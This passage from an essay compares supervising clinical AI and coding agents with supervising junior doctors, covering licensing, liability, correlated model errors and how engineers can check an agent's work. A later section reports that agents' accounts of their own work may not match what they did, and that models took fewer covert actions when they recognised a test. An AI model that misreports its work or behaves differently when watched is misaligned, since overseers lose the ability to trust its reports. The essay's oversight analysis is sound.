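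Other researchers want clinical AI to be licensed. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, point out that the FDA's system for medical software has mostly dealt with narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas a language model can do many. One company may build the model, another may adapt it and a third may add tools, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how licensing would work. An AI would pass examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" in selected health systems. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke the licence.

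In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel support licensing clinical AI, mainly systems that work with little or no supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that the United States is short of tens of thousands of physicians. In his view, AI that assists doctors can stretch the existing supply only so far, and only AI that replaces them for some tasks adds real capacity. To get a licence, a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. Clinicians would then review its cases during a trial period in the clinic where it would work.

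The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would also offer licences, with separate roles for AI that informs and AI that acts autonomously. One of its aims is economic, since it would forbid regulations that protect human clinicians' incomes from competition. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further by letting an authorised AI prescribe drugs without human approval. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) cites surveys suggesting that such AI is unlikely to operate without at least nominal sign-off from a clinician.

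### Where clinical supervision is a good model

Supervisors can reasonably give a coding agent more permissions as it builds a record of good work, just as they can with a junior doctor. A company might first let an agent correct documentation, then write tests, then change features that customers use. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests asking what evidence is enough to allow the next level of action, and whether the system is wasting reviewers' attention on trivial alerts.

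An agent's track record has to come from the same kind of work it will be doing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in newer collections of code but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. These figures measure output, not errors, but they suggest that an agent's success on new code is weak evidence of how it will do on a system from 2012.

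Clinical cases also show that a supervisor needs access to the patient, or at least to someone who can examine the patient. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI agent needs access to its work, or at least to someone who can inspect it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework partly prompted by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, argues that overseers must understand enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. The ICO takes a similar position on automated decisions. An engineer who receives only an agent's summary of its changes is in much the same position as Dinter on the telephone, except that the engineer can read the code directly.

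An agent, like a junior doctor, should also pass uncertain cases to a person who can investigate them. This works only if the agent can recognise which cases are uncertain. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* notes that language models typically state recommendations with high confidence whatever their actual uncertainty. It is therefore safer to set some of the triggers for referral in advance, as Utah did with its hard stops for acne prescriptions. A company could require a named engineer to examine every change that affects payments or passwords, however confident the agent sounds.

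Finally, the depth of checking should depend on what is at stake. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, bases it on how autonomously the agent acts, whether its actions can be reversed, how well people can trace them, and what could happen to patients. It also distinguishes between what an agent is supposed to do and what it could do with the passwords and connections it has. An agent that only drafts reports but holds a password for the patient database should get the level of checking that suits the database.

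### Where the comparison breaks down

**Copies of a model make the same mistakes.** A hospital's 200 doctors have different bad habits, so a colleague will often notice what one of them missed, but 200 copies of a model may all mishandle the same drug interaction. This also makes one copy a poor reviewer of another. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together miss 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% if they miss the same errors.

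The nearest evidence comes from scientific publishing. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. These figures measure what reviewers noticed, not what they missed, so they are only indirect evidence of shared blind spots. But they are a reason to worry about a company where AI writes about 90% of the changes and reviews 84% of them.

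One advantage of shared mistakes is that they repeat, so even a modest sample will eventually reveal a fault that occurs in every clinic, as the calculations for Utah showed. One correction can then fix every copy, whereas correcting a bad habit in 200 doctors takes much longer.

Most doctors are more careful because they know that carelessness can lose them a licence or a lawsuit. Revoking a model's licence protects later patients, but the threat of losing it gives the model no reason to take care, so the penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Bressman and colleagues propose that the supervising clinician and the institution be liable when the AI performs higher-risk functions or holds a restricted licence, and that developers become liable as the AI gains autonomy.

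Making developers liable is sensible, because they can change the model. The rule for restricted licences is more doubtful. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that putting clinicians in charge of checking AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In his example, a specialist judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Either choice could harm the patient, and rejecting the warning also requires extra paperwork and explanation. A clinician should be held responsible for failing to examine the lump, but cannot fix a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

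**An AI agent's track record may belong to an older version.** A surgeon who was competent in March is very likely still competent in April, but an AI agent may be running on a different model by then. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released three new models for the coding tools that He's company used, so yearly retesting could have missed two of them. The usage logs did not show which model a developer was using, so nobody could have kept a separate track record for each.

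The same model can perform differently when given different instructions or tools. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the licence proposed by Bressman and his co-authors would apply to the base model. Bergman told Penn LDI that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning the particular product in a particular clinic. Bergman's position seems stronger, although Bressman's proposal would also have each hospital vet the AI locally, which would address part of the problem.

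A company can test a new version of an AI agent by giving it last year's 1,000 tasks and comparing the results, whereas a hospital cannot send last year's patients to a newly appointed doctor. The company should run each task several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. It should also include recent tasks, in case the old answers were in the new model's training data.

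The reviewer of an AI system may be less expert than the system. A consultant usually knows more medicine than the trainee, which is much of the reason for supervision. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by Emanuel and others argued that human reviewers will lose this advantage over AI. According to Medical Economics, the essay said that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct it is likely to make care worse.

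If the AI is accurate enough, human review can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers but also spoils 1% of the right ones. Across 10,000 answers from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer corrects 500 and spoils 90. If the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the reviewer corrects 5 and spoils about 100. In Google's simulation, the reviewing physicians' edits already worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved.

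It is unclear whether real clinical AI is anywhere near that accurate. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports cardiologist Eric Topol's reply that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies behind it did not test real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that more real-world studies are needed. Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who co-wrote the essay, also have a financial interest in the subject. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

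The argument is also about reviewers who replace the AI's judgment with their own, but a reviewer with new evidence doesn't need to know more than the AI. A nurse who finds that a patient has dangerously low blood pressure has good reason to stop a plan written by a far more knowledgeable system, and a junior engineer can see that a program crashes without being able to write a better one. Reviewers would probably spoil fewer correct answers if they had to point to a failed test or a new finding before making a change.

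**The system's account of itself may be wrong.** A trainee can forget something or cover up a mistake, but a supervisor can usually question the trainee and get some idea of what happened. An agent's explanation may not match what it did, as with the reasons that language models give clinicians. Burugupalli and colleagues describe an agent that ranks hospitals for a drug trial. It may read the trial's requirements correctly and find each hospital's past recruitment, but lose the information about current capacity when one part of the system passes its work to another. The final ranking would still look reasonable. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

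Trainees also behave better when a supervisor is watching, which is one reason hospitals review their ordinary work as well as their examinations. A company can review an agent's work much more thoroughly, because it can record every command the agent gives, and no hospital has such a complete record of a doctor's day.

### What it means to examine an agent's work

Suppose a clinic's booking program sometimes gives two patients the same appointment. An AI agent reports that it has found and fixed the fault and that all the tests passed. An engineer who approves the change without examining anything else is relying entirely on that report.

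The engineer could read the changed code to see whether the correction makes sense and whether the agent altered anything it didn't need to. But a 60-line change can look correct and still fail when it runs with the other 100,000 lines of the program.

Running the program is closer to examining a patient. The engineer can try to book two people into one slot, then restore the old version and try again to confirm that the correction made the difference. Mrs Barnett's lawyers could not rerun the morning with a doctor present. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. If the agent wrongly believed that the fault affected only same-day bookings, the tests it wrote will probably cover only same-day bookings, and they will pass. At least some tests should therefore come from a person, or from records of the double bookings that patients complained about.

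The code and tests would not show whether the agent had copied real patients' records into an unprotected file while looking for the fault. To find out, the engineer needs logs that the computer made automatically, because the agent's own description of its steps is another report that would need checking. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore want validation to cover the steps an agent took, including the sources it consulted and the tools it used, as well as its final answer.

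Few changes need all of this. If an agent has changed the colour of a button, looking at the page is enough. For the double bookings, the engineer should read the code and run an independent test. If the agent had access to patient records, the engineer should also check the logs. These can run to thousands of lines, so the engineer may need a program to search them. A simple search for every use of the patient database is more dependable here than asking a second copy of the agent whether the first behaved well.

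Rerunning a program or restoring an earlier version works only for changes that stay inside the computer. If the agent also emailed 300 patients to cancel their appointments, the engineer can restore the old program in a minute, but some of those patients will already have made other plans. Someone should check such messages before the agent sends them, even if the company reviews most of the agent's code afterwards.
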